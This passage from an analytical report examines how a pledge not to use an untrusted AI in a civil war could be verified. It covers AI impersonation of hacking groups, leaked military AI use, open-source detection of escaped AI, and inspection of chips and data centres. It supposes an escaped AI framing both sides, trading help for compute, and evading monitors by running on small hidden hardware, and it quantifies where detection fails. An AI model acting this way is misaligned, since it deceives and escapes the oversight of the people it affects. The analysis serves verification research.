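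The percentages support a weaker conclusion, because they measure how much of what the AI did was on the group's list, and hacking groups share many techniques. An attack that fits Lazarus might fit APT41 equally well. Showing that an impersonation works would require asking analysts who did not know which group the AI was playing to identify the attacker from the records. Balassone and colleagues do not report such a test. The AI also used only 4% to 34% of each group's listed techniques that the networks allowed. It never wrote custom malware, got in through targeted emails, encrypted its communications with the machines it controlled or covered its tracks. An experienced analyst might be suspicious of a Lazarus operation that used none of Lazarus's own malware.

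The experiment gives better evidence that different attackers who use the same AI will look alike. All five impersonations began with the same techniques. In eight of the ten successful attacks, the AI took over the defenders' security software and used it to control their machines, a technique in none of the five profiles. Balassone and colleagues call the AI's traces "too generic" to tell the groups apart. But all 20 runs used the same model and harness, and other models may behave differently. A preliminary check with a second harness covered only two of the groups.

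Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops the attack framework they used and supplies one of the two defending models to governments. They declare no competing interests, but a finding that their software can pass for a state's hackers is also good advertising for it. They did publish some results unfavorable to the company, whose model lost on the enterprise network and did worse there than Claude.

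### False flags and the evidence that survives them

Hackers framed other groups for their attacks before they had AI. In 2018, malware that disrupted the Winter Olympics in South Korea contained forged traces pointing to Lazarus, and the United States later charged officers of the Russian unit known as APT44 over the attack. Forging those traces took skill and close study of Lazarus's code. Copying a group's published techniques may now take only a page of instructions to a capable model.

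A few impostors are enough to weaken the evidence. Suppose a mediator thinks an attack on the government's network is equally likely to have come from the rebels or from an outsider, then learns that it fits the known habits of the rebels' hackers. If 80% of the rebels' attacks fit those habits and only 4% of outsiders' attacks do, the mediator should be 95% sure that it was the rebels. If a fifth of the outsiders imitate the rebels and succeed 80% of the time, that falls to 81%. If half of them do, it falls to 66%. The rebels can also truthfully point out that anybody could have copied them, whether or not they are guilty.

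The untrusted AI itself might have a reason to frame each side for attacks on the other. If the government and rebel commands both refuse its help, it could attack each in the other's style until one decides that the pledge not to use it is worthless. The government would then see that a forbidden system was attacking it with the habits of the rebels' hackers, even though the rebels had kept their pledge.

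Servers and payment records are harder to copy than habits. An impostor can read about the rebels' techniques, but to attack from a server the rebels have used for years, it would have to break into that server. Somebody also has to rent the computers and pay for the accounts, which leaves records with banks and cloud companies. But states try to hide these links. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists networks that a state can plausibly deny owning among the usual resources of state hackers. Lohn also notes that criminal groups sometimes act under the direction or influence of the country that shelters them, so a payment traced to a criminal may not show who he was working for.

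Motive helps identify an attacker who steals something only one party wants. Criminals steal what they can sell, while the government's defence plans are mainly useful to the rebels. But an outsider who wanted to wreck the pledge would steal the same plans to frame the rebels. Later events may show which of them did it, because the rebels would act on the plans, whereas the outsider would mainly need the government to discover the theft.

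## How AI use inside militaries has become known

Unlike a hacking agent, an AI that helps a headquarters choose targets or plan an offensive may leave the enemy nothing to examine except the attack, which human officers could have ordered without AI. In the cases below, outsiders learned about the AI from people who talked or from published documents, not from the operations themselves.

### Israeli officers describe Lavender

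*Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, revealed that the Israeli army was using an AI system, also called Lavender, to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to +972 Magazine, the evidence came from six intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets. They said that in the first weeks the army relied almost completely on the system, which marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians.

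A human still approved each strike. But in a passage that Longreads (2024) excerpted, one officer described the staff as a "rubber stamp" and said they spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. At that rate, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Hamas could count the strikes, and a sudden rise might have made it suspect automation, but more analysts or a longer prewar target list could also have caused the rise.

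According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the army had been using Lavender since the war began on 7 October 2023, about six months before the story appeared. An earlier hint came in 2021, when the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, published a book under a pen name that proposed a machine of this kind to remove the "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. The Conversation notes that +972 had also reported in 2023 on Habsora, a system that picked out buildings to bomb.

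The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants and called its software a tool for analysts. The officers also said that a person made the final decision, but they disagreed with the army about how much that person decided. A faction accused of breaking a pledge could defend itself in the same way, by admitting that it had the software and denying that the software chose anything.

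The six officers were anonymous, so outsiders could not question them. However, six first-hand accounts are harder to dismiss than one, and Fortune (2024) reports that +972 shared them with the Guardian, which gave a second newsroom a chance to assess them.

### Claude and the raid on Venezuela

On 3 January 2026, American special forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. On 13 February, 41 days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that the operation had used Anthropic's Claude. It cited unnamed people familiar with the matter and said the military had access to Claude through Palantir, a data company that works for the Defense Department. Reuters could not immediately verify the story, and Anthropic, Palantir and the government did not immediately reply to its questions (*US used Anthropic's Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*, 2026).

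Axios then found two sources of its own and quoted a senior administration official, who complained that Anthropic had asked whether the raid used its software. The official said the question suggested that Anthropic might not approve "if it was". That remark is hard to explain if Claude played no part, but it does not confirm that Claude did. Anthropic told Fox News that it could not comment on whether any specific operation had used Claude or another model.

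The reports named Claude but did not establish what it had done. A Guardian article republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre pointed out that Claude could do anything from processing PDFs to piloting drones, uses that a pledge might treat very differently. The early reports also did not specify the version of Claude.

Accounts also differ on what Anthropic asked Palantir. The official said that Anthropic asked whether the raid had used Claude. Daily Sabah's *US reportedly used Anthropic's AI model Claude in Maduro capture* (2026) reports that an Anthropic employee asked how Claude was used. According to Scientific American, Anthropic disputed any suggestion that it was signalling disapproval of a particular operation.

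The difference matters to a mediator who hopes to rely on vendors' records. When state hackers rented Claude directly, Anthropic could read their requests. But if the official's account of the raid is right, Anthropic did not know whether its model was used in it. When an army obtains a permitted model through a contractor, even an honest vendor may therefore be unable to say what the army did with it.

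The episode also shows why contractors are a likely source of leaks. According to Scientific American, Anthropic and the Pentagon were already in difficult talks over permitted uses of Claude, and the question about the raid made the talks harder. Officials, the vendor and the contractor each had their own version of events, and at least one official was angry enough to talk to a reporter.

### Chinese researchers publish their work

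*Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), a November 2024 Reuters report, described a Chinese academic paper about a military chatbot called ChatBIT. Six researchers wrote the paper, including some from two institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). They took a version of Llama, a model that Meta lets anyone download, and trained it further on 100,000 military dialogue records. They meant ChatBIT to gather intelligence and answer questions for commanders, and hoped to use it later for planning and command decisions.

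Meta's licence forbids military use, and the company called any use by the PLA unauthorised. But Meta can do little to enforce the rule, because it keeps no record of what people do with a model on their own computers. China's Defence Ministry and the researchers' institutions did not reply to Reuters.

The model is identified more clearly here than in the other cases because its users named it, but press accounts leave its version in doubt. Pomfret and Pang call it Llama 2 and say that Meta released it in February 2023, but Meta released the original Llama that month and Llama 2 in July. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024), a study for the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, also mentions Llama 2 but cites the paper that introduced the original. An investigator would have to check the Chinese paper to determine the version. Cheung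 dates that paper to March 2024 and Reuters dates it to June, so it had been public for five to eight months when the story broke.

Cheung lists similar work by Chinese arms makers. Researchers at the aircraft manufacturer AVIC used Llama 2 to help choose how to jam enemy radar, and reported that it raised simulation scores by about 25 to 31%. Researchers at the weapons company NORINCO studied using Llama to control simulated forces in training exercises.

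The papers show that military researchers experimented with Llama, an American model, but they are not enough to support Cheung's conclusion that adapted versions of it are improving China's defence capabilities. ChatBIT's makers tested its language quality against Vicuna, a small model that other researchers had also built from Llama, and did not disclose whether the army had put ChatBIT into service. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called ChatBIT's military training data a "drop in the ocean" and questioned what the researchers had achieved. Evidence of experiments would be enough to prove a breach only if the pledge banned them.

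These researchers also had little reason to hide their use of Llama. It violated a company's licence, with little consequence for them, but broke no promise to a rival, and publishing is an ordinary part of a research career. If China had pledged not to use Llama, its army would presumably have told them not to publish.

### Procurement notices

Some armies also publish notices for the software they want to buy. *Harnessed Lightning*, a 2021 report by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), drew on more than 66,000 procurement records that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies published in 2020. CSET found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment and estimated that AI or autonomy accounted for 1.9% of the public contracts that the PLA awarded between April and November. It estimated that the PLA spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, and described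 this figure as a minimum.

It was often hard to tell what a contract was for. A research assistant who checked how the 343 contracts had been sorted into seven kinds of use disagreed half the time on the first attempt, according to a newsletter that CSET quotes in *IBM Watson Leaves China in Defeat* (2021). A buyer who wanted to disguise a purchase could make the description even vaguer.

*China's Military AI Wish List*, a February 2026 CSET report by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, examined more than 9,000 requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Some were for tools to support targeting, produce deepfakes or find American ships. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Probasco and colleagues think the requests were so explicit because the PLA wanted bids from commercial companies that had never worked for it.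 Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests the projects were experiments, and none was for a major weapons system.

A request shows what a unit wanted, but the unit may never have received it. Award notices are better evidence. Another CSET study found 2,857 of them for AI-related work in the same two years, with 1,560 organisations winning contracts. But even an award does not show that anyone used the product in an operation. CSET has continued to use these documents, most recently in *The National Security Case for Limiting China’s Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026).

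Readers now have to take some of this evidence on trust. The requests behind the February report are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues omitted references to individual documents because of their sensitivity, although they invite readers to contact them about sources. Their data also do not include classified purchases, where a forbidden system would most likely appear.

### Which factions get exposed

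| Case | Source | Delay before the public learned | What was identified | The state's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender | Six intelligence officers | About 6 months from first use in the war | The system's name | Denied that AI identified militants |
| Claude in Venezuela | Unnamed people | 41 days from the raid | The model family | No formal confirmation |
| ChatBIT | Academic paper | 5 to 8 months from the paper, with no known use | The model family and size | No reply |
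| PLA contracts, 2020 | Procurement notices | About a year from the contracts | Types of use | Published the notices itself |
| PLA requests, 2023–24 | Procurement notices | 14 to 37 months from the requests | The functions the PLA wanted | Published the requests itself |

People revealed how Israel and the United States used AI in operations, whereas the Chinese evidence came from documents about research and purchases. Five cases are too few to prove a rule, but the difference is to be expected. Israeli and American journalists can publish stories that embarrass their own armies, and their sources can hope to remain anonymous. A Chinese officer who described a secret targeting system would take a much greater risk, and Chinese newspapers would be unlikely to print the story. A state can also stop publishing procurement notices far more easily than it can stop thousands of people from talking.

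A secret is also more likely to come out when more people know it. Suppose each person who knows has a 1% chance of revealing it to a journalist, independently of the others. The chance that it comes out is 99% if 500 people know, 63% if 100 know, and 6% if only a general and five aides know. In a closed society, each person's chance might be 0.1%, which would lower those figures to 39%, 10% and 0.6%. Many officers had to work with Lavender's lists every day, whereas knowledge of a single plan from an untrusted AI could be limited to six people.

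This affects how much a mediator should infer from an absence of leaks. Suppose the mediator thinks a faction has a 10% chance of cheating, and that 100 of its people would know if it were. If nothing leaks, the mediator should lower that estimate to about 4% for the open faction but only to 9% for the closed one. If only six people would know, the absence of leaks should barely change the estimate for either.

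In the civil war, the government might have a parliament, a free press and dozens of contractors, while the rebels have a small command that shoots informers. The government could reasonably worry that the pledge would bind only its own side. It might refuse to sign unless the rebels accepted inspection, and the rebels would object that inspectors would learn more of their secrets than newspapers had revealed of the government's.

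Leaks can also be false. A rebel sympathiser in the government's headquarters could invent a story about a forbidden system, and an editor might be unable to check it. The mediator would do better to count the people with separate access to the facts who agree, as the six Israeli officers did, than the newspapers that have repeated the story.

### Looking for an escaped AI in public information

If insiders stay silent, outsiders can look for signs the AI itself has left in public. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., June 2026), a study from the AI Governance Taskforce at Arcadia Impact, examines whether open-source intelligence could find AI systems that have escaped human control. Open-source intelligence means drawing conclusions from information anyone can collect without covert access, such as company filings, social media posts and public records of internet addresses.

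Bollinger and colleagues consider two scenarios. In one, an AI escapes from its developer and gathers money and computers. In the other, an institution gives an AI legitimate access, and the AI gradually exceeds its instructions. They imagine a defence ministry whose logistics system reroutes supplies on its own judgement for six months, until front-line troops run short in battle.

The study took twelve weeks and combined a review of published research with 14 interviews with experts on AI, cybersecurity and investigations. The interviews took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Some of the main conclusions rest on only a few of the experts. Three assessed how an AI's behaviour might reveal it, and four discussed traces in computer networks. Nobody had confirmed a case of an AI operating on its own in this way, so the experts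 were making predictions. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that their methods remain untested on real incidents.

They list 12 signs and rate each by how feasible it is to observe and how much it would reveal. The table gives seven of them, with an assessment of how useful each would be if a faction had enlisted the AI.

| Sign | Feasibility | Value | If a faction has enlisted the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
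| Conversations that users publish, showing an AI deceiving or disobeying them | High | High | Staff would have to publish secret work |
| Far more thorough work than the task needs, or great skill spent on a trivial goal | High | High | May show in hacking, but hardly in a battle plan |
| Network traffic to companies that run AI models | Medium | High | Absent if the faction runs the model itself |
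| Plausible explanations that hide what the AI is doing | Medium | High | Needs the faction's internal records |
| Unexpected connections, or copies on other computers | Low without regulators' access to data | High | The faction can supply the computers |
| Purchases, budgets and official filings that show an institution drifting | High | Medium | Exists only if the faction publishes them |
| Continuous activity at a pace no human could keep up | Medium | Low | Easy to disguise |

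The other five are leaked keys and other traces in public code, reports to databases of AI incidents, the security records of AI suppliers, habits such as favouring certain domain names, and decisions that a human would be unlikely to make.

The experts who discussed behaviour considered thoroughness a more reliable sign of AI use than speed. One said that a human hacker, short of time and energy, might disguise a single part of a program, whereas an AI might disguise all of it. The Hugging Face intrusion a month later partly fits this description, since OpenAI's agents searched very skilfully for the answers to a test and repeated work they had already finished. But those agents had no commander trying to hide them, and one case cannot show how often human hackers would raise the same suspicion.

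One interviewee, a cybersecurity director, called monitoring traffic to AI providers "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". The director reasoned that an advanced model needs at least eight to 16 specialised chips, and some designs need 72 or more, so most AI agents have to send their requests to one of a few companies. But ordinary software developers send the same kind of traffic all day. Eight to 16 chips also fit in one or two servers, which a rebel command with a foreign sponsor could keep in a single room. Bollinger and colleagues conclude that an AI running entirely on its operator's own machines leaves outside observers almost nothing to detect.

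If a faction enlisted an AI, many of the signs that Bollinger and colleagues list would disappear. An AI that had escaped alone would have to obtain computers, money and internet access, and each of those could leave a trace. A faction's own officers would provide them, signing the orders and paying the bills. Bollinger and colleagues do not cover deliberate misuse by humans. Their scenario of an AI inside an institution is closer to enlistment, and they find such an AI harder to detect from outside because its access is authorised.

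Their methods could be more useful before anyone accepts the AI's help. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched more than 183,000 publicly shared conversations with AI systems and found 698 credible incidents of scheming, such as deceiving users or getting round safeguards, between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number rose 4.9-fold over that period. Some of the increase could be due to more people using AI or posting about it, and these incidents were far less serious than an escape. Still, such monitoring might alert a mediator that a dangerous system was at large early enough to warn both commands before it approached them.

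After that, the best evidence would probably be inside the headquarters. Several of the experts described people checking an AI's work less carefully as it proves useful, until it is making decisions they never meant to hand over. An officer described something similar when he said he spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets. A rival watching the strikes could not have measured that time, and the public learned of it only because the officer chose to talk.

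## Inspecting weapons, data centres and chips

Even if nobody inside a headquarters talks, a pledge could let each side inspect the other's machines. Researchers have proposed such inspections for weapons and data centres. Inspectors would look for AI inside a drone, count chips, or attach instruments that record what computers are doing. But most of these schemes are meant to verify other promises, such as a ban on weapons that fire without human approval or a cap on the computation used to train a model. A general who asks a forbidden model for a plan of attack and then gives the orders himself breaks neither rule.

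### Sealed records of human decisions

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) proposed that inspectors check attacks by remotely controlled weapons afterwards for proof that a person had decided on each one. They thought it virtually impossible to show that a drone's software had no autonomous mode, because an army might be able to add one just by installing a new program. Both belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers who want limits on military robots.

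The operator's console would record what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander, and the army would keep this record. When the operator ordered an attack, a device on the console would turn the last stretch of the record into a hash, a short string of characters that would be completely different if anyone changed a single bit of the original. Gubrud and Altmann called the device a "glass box" because everyone would know how it worked. It would store the hash with the time and send both to a similar box on the drone, which would record when the weapon fired.

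Inspectors would collect the hashes on regular visits. They would learn nothing about the attacks, because nobody can work back from a hash to the record. If the enemy later claimed that a drone had attacked on its own, the inspectors could ask for the record, compute its hash and compare it with the one they had collected. A match would show that the army had not altered the record since the attack, and the recorded times would show whether the command came before the shot.

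Records like these could have settled part of the dispute over Lavender, where the Israeli army and its officers disagreed about how much humans decided. If the sealed record covered the whole review, it would show whether an officer had spent 20 seconds or 20 minutes on a target. But Gubrud and Altmann also wanted commanders to be able to tell combatants from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment or its processing of raw data, a standard few modern armies could meet. In the civil war described earlier, both commands use permitted AI to sort drone footage, so both would break that rule every day.

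A sealed record also shows only what happened at the console. An operator who takes a target from a forbidden AI's list leaves the same record as one who takes it from an analyst's list. A pledge could extend sealing to plans by requiring each headquarters to send a mediator a hash of its planning files every night. After a suspicious offensive, the mediator could ask to see the drafts of the plan. A cheat would have to forge a plausible series of human drafts beforehand, which is more work than denying everything, but the forbidden AI could write those drafts too.

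Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, conceded that it might be impractical to verify a ban on autonomous weapons, and argued for verifying human control of each use of force instead. This is easier because a state can produce evidence of something its people did. A faction that has promised not to use an untrusted AI has to show that it never did so, which no record of a particular attack can prove.

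### Looking for AI inside a weapon

Because armies guard their software and inspectors may not understand it, Mittelsteadt proposed that inspectors read only the relevant parts of a drone's software. Under a ban on machines deciding to fire, this would be the part that releases the weapons, while other parts, such as fuel management, could stay closed. Inspectors would assume that every closed part contained AI and would trace where the command to fire could come from. The drone would pass if only a human operator could send the command, through a short piece of checking code that the inspectors had read, and fail if a closed part could send it.

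Inspectors could also open the drone and look for AI chips, which would probably expose fewer secrets. Mittelsteadt recommends this only as a first pass, because ordinary processors can also run AI, though more slowly, and may be good enough for a small drone. Neither inspection would do much to verify the pledge. A drone could pass both while its operator in a bunker followed instructions from a forbidden AI. If the drone failed, inspectors would still have to find out which AI it contained.

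An army could also change the software as soon as the inspectors left. One of Mittelsteadt's remedies is a sensor that learns the pattern of electromagnetic radiation a drone's computer gives off while running approved software, and reports any departure from it. Research funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used a similar method to detect malicious software more than 99% of the time. Mittelsteadt gives no rate of false alarms. He warns that worn circuits, power lines and radar jamming can all change the radiation, and a drone would face a lot of jamming in combat.

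His other main remedy is to keep a hash of the approved software and compare it at later inspections. To show how short a hash is, he reduces the Book of Genesis, nearly 40,000 words, to 64 characters. A mediator could identify models the same way, with each side submitting a hash of every model it was allowed to use. If an inspector found a model on a server and its hash matched one on the list, the model would almost certainly be identical to the approved one. Recognising a model from its behaviour is far less reliable.

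Hashes would work only for a list of permitted models, because changing a single number in a forbidden model would give it a completely different hash. Both sides would also have to register every update.

Even a perfect match between two models does not show what their aims are. Inspectors under the INF Treaty could tell the SS-20 missile from the SS-25 by the neutrons their warheads gave off, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* finds no comparable instrument for AI. An inspector can show that two models are different files, but the rivals have to agree beforehand on which one to trust.

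*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, rates how well states could verify different kinds of AI agreement. It describes the prospects for regulating AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" even after five years of serious effort, but rates the prospects for data centres much higher.

### Six ways to check a data centre

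Baker and colleagues describe a scheme in which each state declares its large groups of AI chips and, with protection for its secrets, what it has run on them. The other side then has to check four things: that the declared work is what ran, that it followed the rules, that the declared chips did nothing else, and that no large group of chips was left undeclared. A cheating state will choose the easiest check to evade, so the scheme is only about as reliable as its weakest check.

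They describe six layers of verification, each of which might eventually perform all four checks by itself. The table's last column gives their view of whether each layer could also deal with small-scale use of a frontier model.

| Layer | What it observes | How mature it is | Small-scale use of a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Which models, data and code each chip ran | Early versions exist, but states could probably hack them | Might detect it |
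| Network taps | Data that chips or servers exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Might detect it |
| Analogue sensors | Power draw, temperature, electromagnetic signals | Needs new sensors and better methods of analysis | Could miss it within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff choose to report | Nearly ready to use | Too few people would know |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent or revealing answers | Long used in other fields | Too few people would know |
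| National intelligence | What spies, hackers and intercepts can collect | Already in use | Too few people would know |

An AI chip with the right security features could sign a certificate identifying the model, data and code that produced each result. Chip designers already offer early versions of these features, and the UK AI Security Institute has used some in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined. But the features would be much harder to secure against a determined state. Intel reported 55 flaws discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such technology. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

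Devices outside the chips avoid some of this difficulty, because the two sides could design them together and keep them simple. Network taps would record samples of the data moving between chips, and power meters would show how hard the chips were working. Inspectors could rerun random pieces of the declared work on computers both sides trusted and compare the results. They could then check whether the declared work accounted for all the electricity the chips used.

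The methods that rely on people are cheaper and would be available sooner. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, not counting staff at its partner Microsoft. If each of them had a 1% chance of revealing a secret, as in the earlier calculation, there would be a 94% chance that at least one of them would reveal it. Baker and colleagues warn that this protection could weaken as AI takes over more of the work.

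They also mention a simpler kind of check, in which inspectors test the AI products that a company offers to the public through its website or programming interface. They admit that such checks would miss large deployments that are not public, such as disinformation farms or AI systems carrying out cyber attacks. A dishonest company might also recognise the tests and answer them with a different model. The checks would miss almost everything a faction would want from an untrusted AI, such as secret planning, because the faction would not make that use public.

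Estimates of when the better methods could be ready vary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says the vast majority of mechanisms it covers need years of research first. According to the report, engineers could design and test one of them, a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and monitors it, in less than two years. Harack and colleagues think devices outside the chip might take as little as several months of focused work. They think rules about computing in data centres cannot be verified now, but could be after five years of serious effort.

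A prototype is also much easier to make than a working system. Baker and colleagues say that precise monitoring might require a sensor or tap for every AI chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the number of frontier AI chips worldwide at 20.2 million. Even if a design took only months, building and installing devices for a large share of those chips would take much longer.

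Both sides would also need somewhere neutral to examine the evidence. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that the two states build and guard together. One state would send in its real data and the other its secret tests, and only the verdict would come out. However, declaring ordinary data centres would show an enemy where to strike, and this risk could stop two armies at war from agreeing to inspection. Harack and colleagues suggest research into data centres housed in containers, which inspectors could check and monitor and an army could then move to an undisclosed place.

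### Designs published in 2026

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device on the cables connecting a data centre to the outside world. It would hash everything that passed in or out. The inspected state would keep the traffic and produce whatever samples the inspectors chose, for checking in a secure facility. If the state had secretly run something else, it would have to send the results out through these cables, and its records would not match the hashes.

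Much of the design addresses mistrust of the device itself. Optical splitters, which divide a beam of light without any electronics, would let the inspected state confirm that only hashes reached the inspectors. The state might hide messages in the normally random parts of network traffic, so the device would replace these parts with random numbers that both sides had generated together. It would also alter the timing of messages so that the timing could not carry a code. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

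The inspectors would check only a random sample of the traffic. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of the state's records were false, 3,200 checks would find at least one with 96% confidence. Sampling works well against a large violation. But if the only false records were ten messages from one planning session, among a million honest ones, the same 3,200 checks would have about a 3% chance of finding any. The inspectors would need about 320,000 checks to reach 96%. They might be able to check all of a small faction's traffic, but a large army or its cloud provider would generate too much.

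An officer inside the building could read a plan of attack off a screen and walk out, so the plan may not need to leave by cable. Cankaya and colleagues assume that someone else is physically monitoring the site, and they leave the search for undeclared data centres to others.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorted governance mechanisms by feasibility. Most of those feasible now help with monitoring or administrative enforcement. The mechanisms a treaty would need most still require research and development. These include meters built into chips, proofs of how a developer trained a model, and hardware off-switches.

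### How small one copy of a model is

These schemes would suit a pledge not to use untrusted AI if using a powerful AI took about as much hardware as making one, but it takes far less.

According to Baker and colleagues, frontier AI development was approaching the use of hundreds of thousands of high-end chips by early 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 chips of a standard type draw about 10 megawatts of electricity, or 1 kilowatt each, so a training run on 100,000 chips would draw about 100 megawatts. The cybersecurity director quoted earlier estimates that running an advanced model takes at least eight to 16 chips, or 72 or more for some designs. The table converts these chip counts to power at 1 kilowatt per chip and compares them with 10 megawatts, the size of site that Koopmanschap and Barten say satellites can reliably find.

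| Activity | Chips | Power | Compared with a site satellites can reliably find |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of an advanced model | 8 to 16 | 8 to 16 kW | 625 to 1,250 times smaller |
| One copy of a larger design | 72 | 72 kW | About 140 times smaller |
| Smallest site satellites can reliably find | 10,000 | 10 MW | The same |
| Frontier training run, early 2025 | 100,000 or more | 100 MW or more | At least 10 times larger |

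The smallest copy in the table would use about as much power as a home charger for an electric car. A faction could run about 140 copies of the 72-chip model, or more than 600 copies of the 16-chip model, before its data centre was large enough for satellites to find reliably.

These figures are rough because the number of chips per copy comes from a single interviewee and newer chips can draw more power than the standard type. But the errors would have to be very large to change the conclusion. If a model needed 720 chips, ten times as many as the larger design, those chips would draw only about a fourteenth of the power of the smallest site that satellites can reliably find.

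Military planning with AI can also take little computing time. Running 1,000 chips for two months, which is less than Baker and colleagues count as large-scale use, takes 1.44 million chip-hours. A copy of an AI running on 72 chips uses 360 chip-hours in a five-hour planning session, or 1/4,000 of that. The same copy could advise a general day and night for a year and still use less than half of the 1.44 million.

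Some of the schemes deliberately allow this kind of use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers it especially promising to limit the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group, so they could answer questions in text but could not efficiently join a large training run. This would be a good way to stop a state from secretly training a new model, but a general could still consult an existing one.

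### What inspectors could still find

If inspectors cannot find a small group of chips from outside, they could try to track every chip from the factory onwards. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible for new chips because few companies can make them. Almost all advanced AI chips come from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and only three firms make the fast memory they need. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that inspectors could estimate a chip's location by timing its replies to servers around the world, though anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the replies.

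Existing chips are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that somewhere between hundreds of thousands and millions have no known owner. Even 300,000 missing chips would be enough for more than 4,000 copies of a 72-chip model. Baker and colleagues suggest that chip-tracking rules could exempt people who own only a few chips. That would be reasonable for a treaty about training, but it would also exempt the rebels' planner. Harack and colleagues point out that the best consumer graphics cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so a faction might not need to buy AI chips.

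A copy hidden inside a declared data centre would be hard to find with power meters. A copy running on sixteen chips would use only 0.16% of the chips in a centre with 10,000, so a meter with an error of 1% could miss six such copies running at once. Staff would also be less likely to expose a hidden copy than a training project, because only a handful of them would need to know about the copy.

Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about chip security and network taps. A developer could encrypt a model so that only monitored chips could run it, which might let inspectors account for every use. This would be a valuable precaution for companies still training their most capable systems. It would be too late in the civil war, where the forbidden system has already escaped or been passed around, and anyone with an unencrypted copy can run it on unmonitored chips.

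*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a much stricter rule. If inspectors cannot be confident that AI hardware is not being used for something prohibited, its owner must switch it off and the inspectors must keep checking that it stays off. Under the proposal, measurements from outside a data centre, such as its power use, heat and network traffic, would provide only clues, and inspectors would probably need some combination of cameras, features inside the chips and visits to the site. The government and rebels could adopt this rule, but both would lose the permitted AI that translates their intercepts, and each would still worry about chips the other had not declared.

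Inspectors might have a better chance of finding what the AI got in return, such as the server farms in Shulman's scenario. A few dozen chips would be enough to advise a general, but an AI that wanted to run many copies of itself or train a successor would want thousands. Satellites, power records and missing chips could reveal a site that large. An AI that expected inspectors could ask for many small sites instead, but the faction would then need more people and deliveries, any of which could expose the arrangement. Monitoring could therefore miss the AI's help with an offensive but still detect the computing power it received in return, which could do the most lasting damage to both factions.

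### When the computers are abroad

The rebels may not need their own chips. If a foreign sponsor runs the forbidden system, inspectors could search every building in rebel territory, find no AI hardware, and still miss the breach.

Only text has to cross the border. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a model's answers carry about 200 bytes of packaging for each token, the word or part of a word that a model produces at one step. At that rate, a 10,000-word attack plan would be about 3 megabytes, roughly the size of a phone photograph. An encrypted message or a courier with a memory card could carry it.

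Most of the proposals pay little attention to this possibility. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would restrict access to cloud computing for states that had not joined. Two others would require companies that rent out computing power to check their customers' identities. These rules would help if the rebels rented from an unsuspecting company, which would have records and a reason to cooperate. A sponsor that wanted the rebels to win would have no reason to check its customer and would not want to report him.

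Baker and colleagues recognise that a state outside an agreement could rent computing power to one inside it, and suggest keeping AI hardware in cooperative states. Within an agreement, they would make cloud companies and host governments responsible for reporting violations on their own computers. If a host failed to report a violation it should have noticed, the other parties could treat it as an accomplice. A sponsor would face this risk only if it had joined the pledge, and a large power would have little reason to open its data centres to inspection for the sake of another country's civil war. Even if it did, a copy running on 72 chips would use less than 1% of a centre with 10,000 chips, and the sponsor's own engineers would be running it.

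The government's best chance might then be a warning from another state that was already spying on the sponsor. Baker and colleagues expect weaker states to rely on stronger states' intelligence agencies in much the same way. But a state that spies on the rebels' sponsor probably wants the rebels to lose, and the government could not inspect the sponsor's computers to check the warning.

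## Pledges made without inspection, 2024 to 2026

No government or armed faction appears to have publicly promised not to use untrusted AI. The closest promises came from the United States, China and six American companies. Between November 2024 and November 2026, they made commitments about human control of weapons, audits of powerful models, and warnings about AI accidents. None agreed to inspection, even the limited kind that researchers have designed for data centres.

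### The decision to use nuclear weapons

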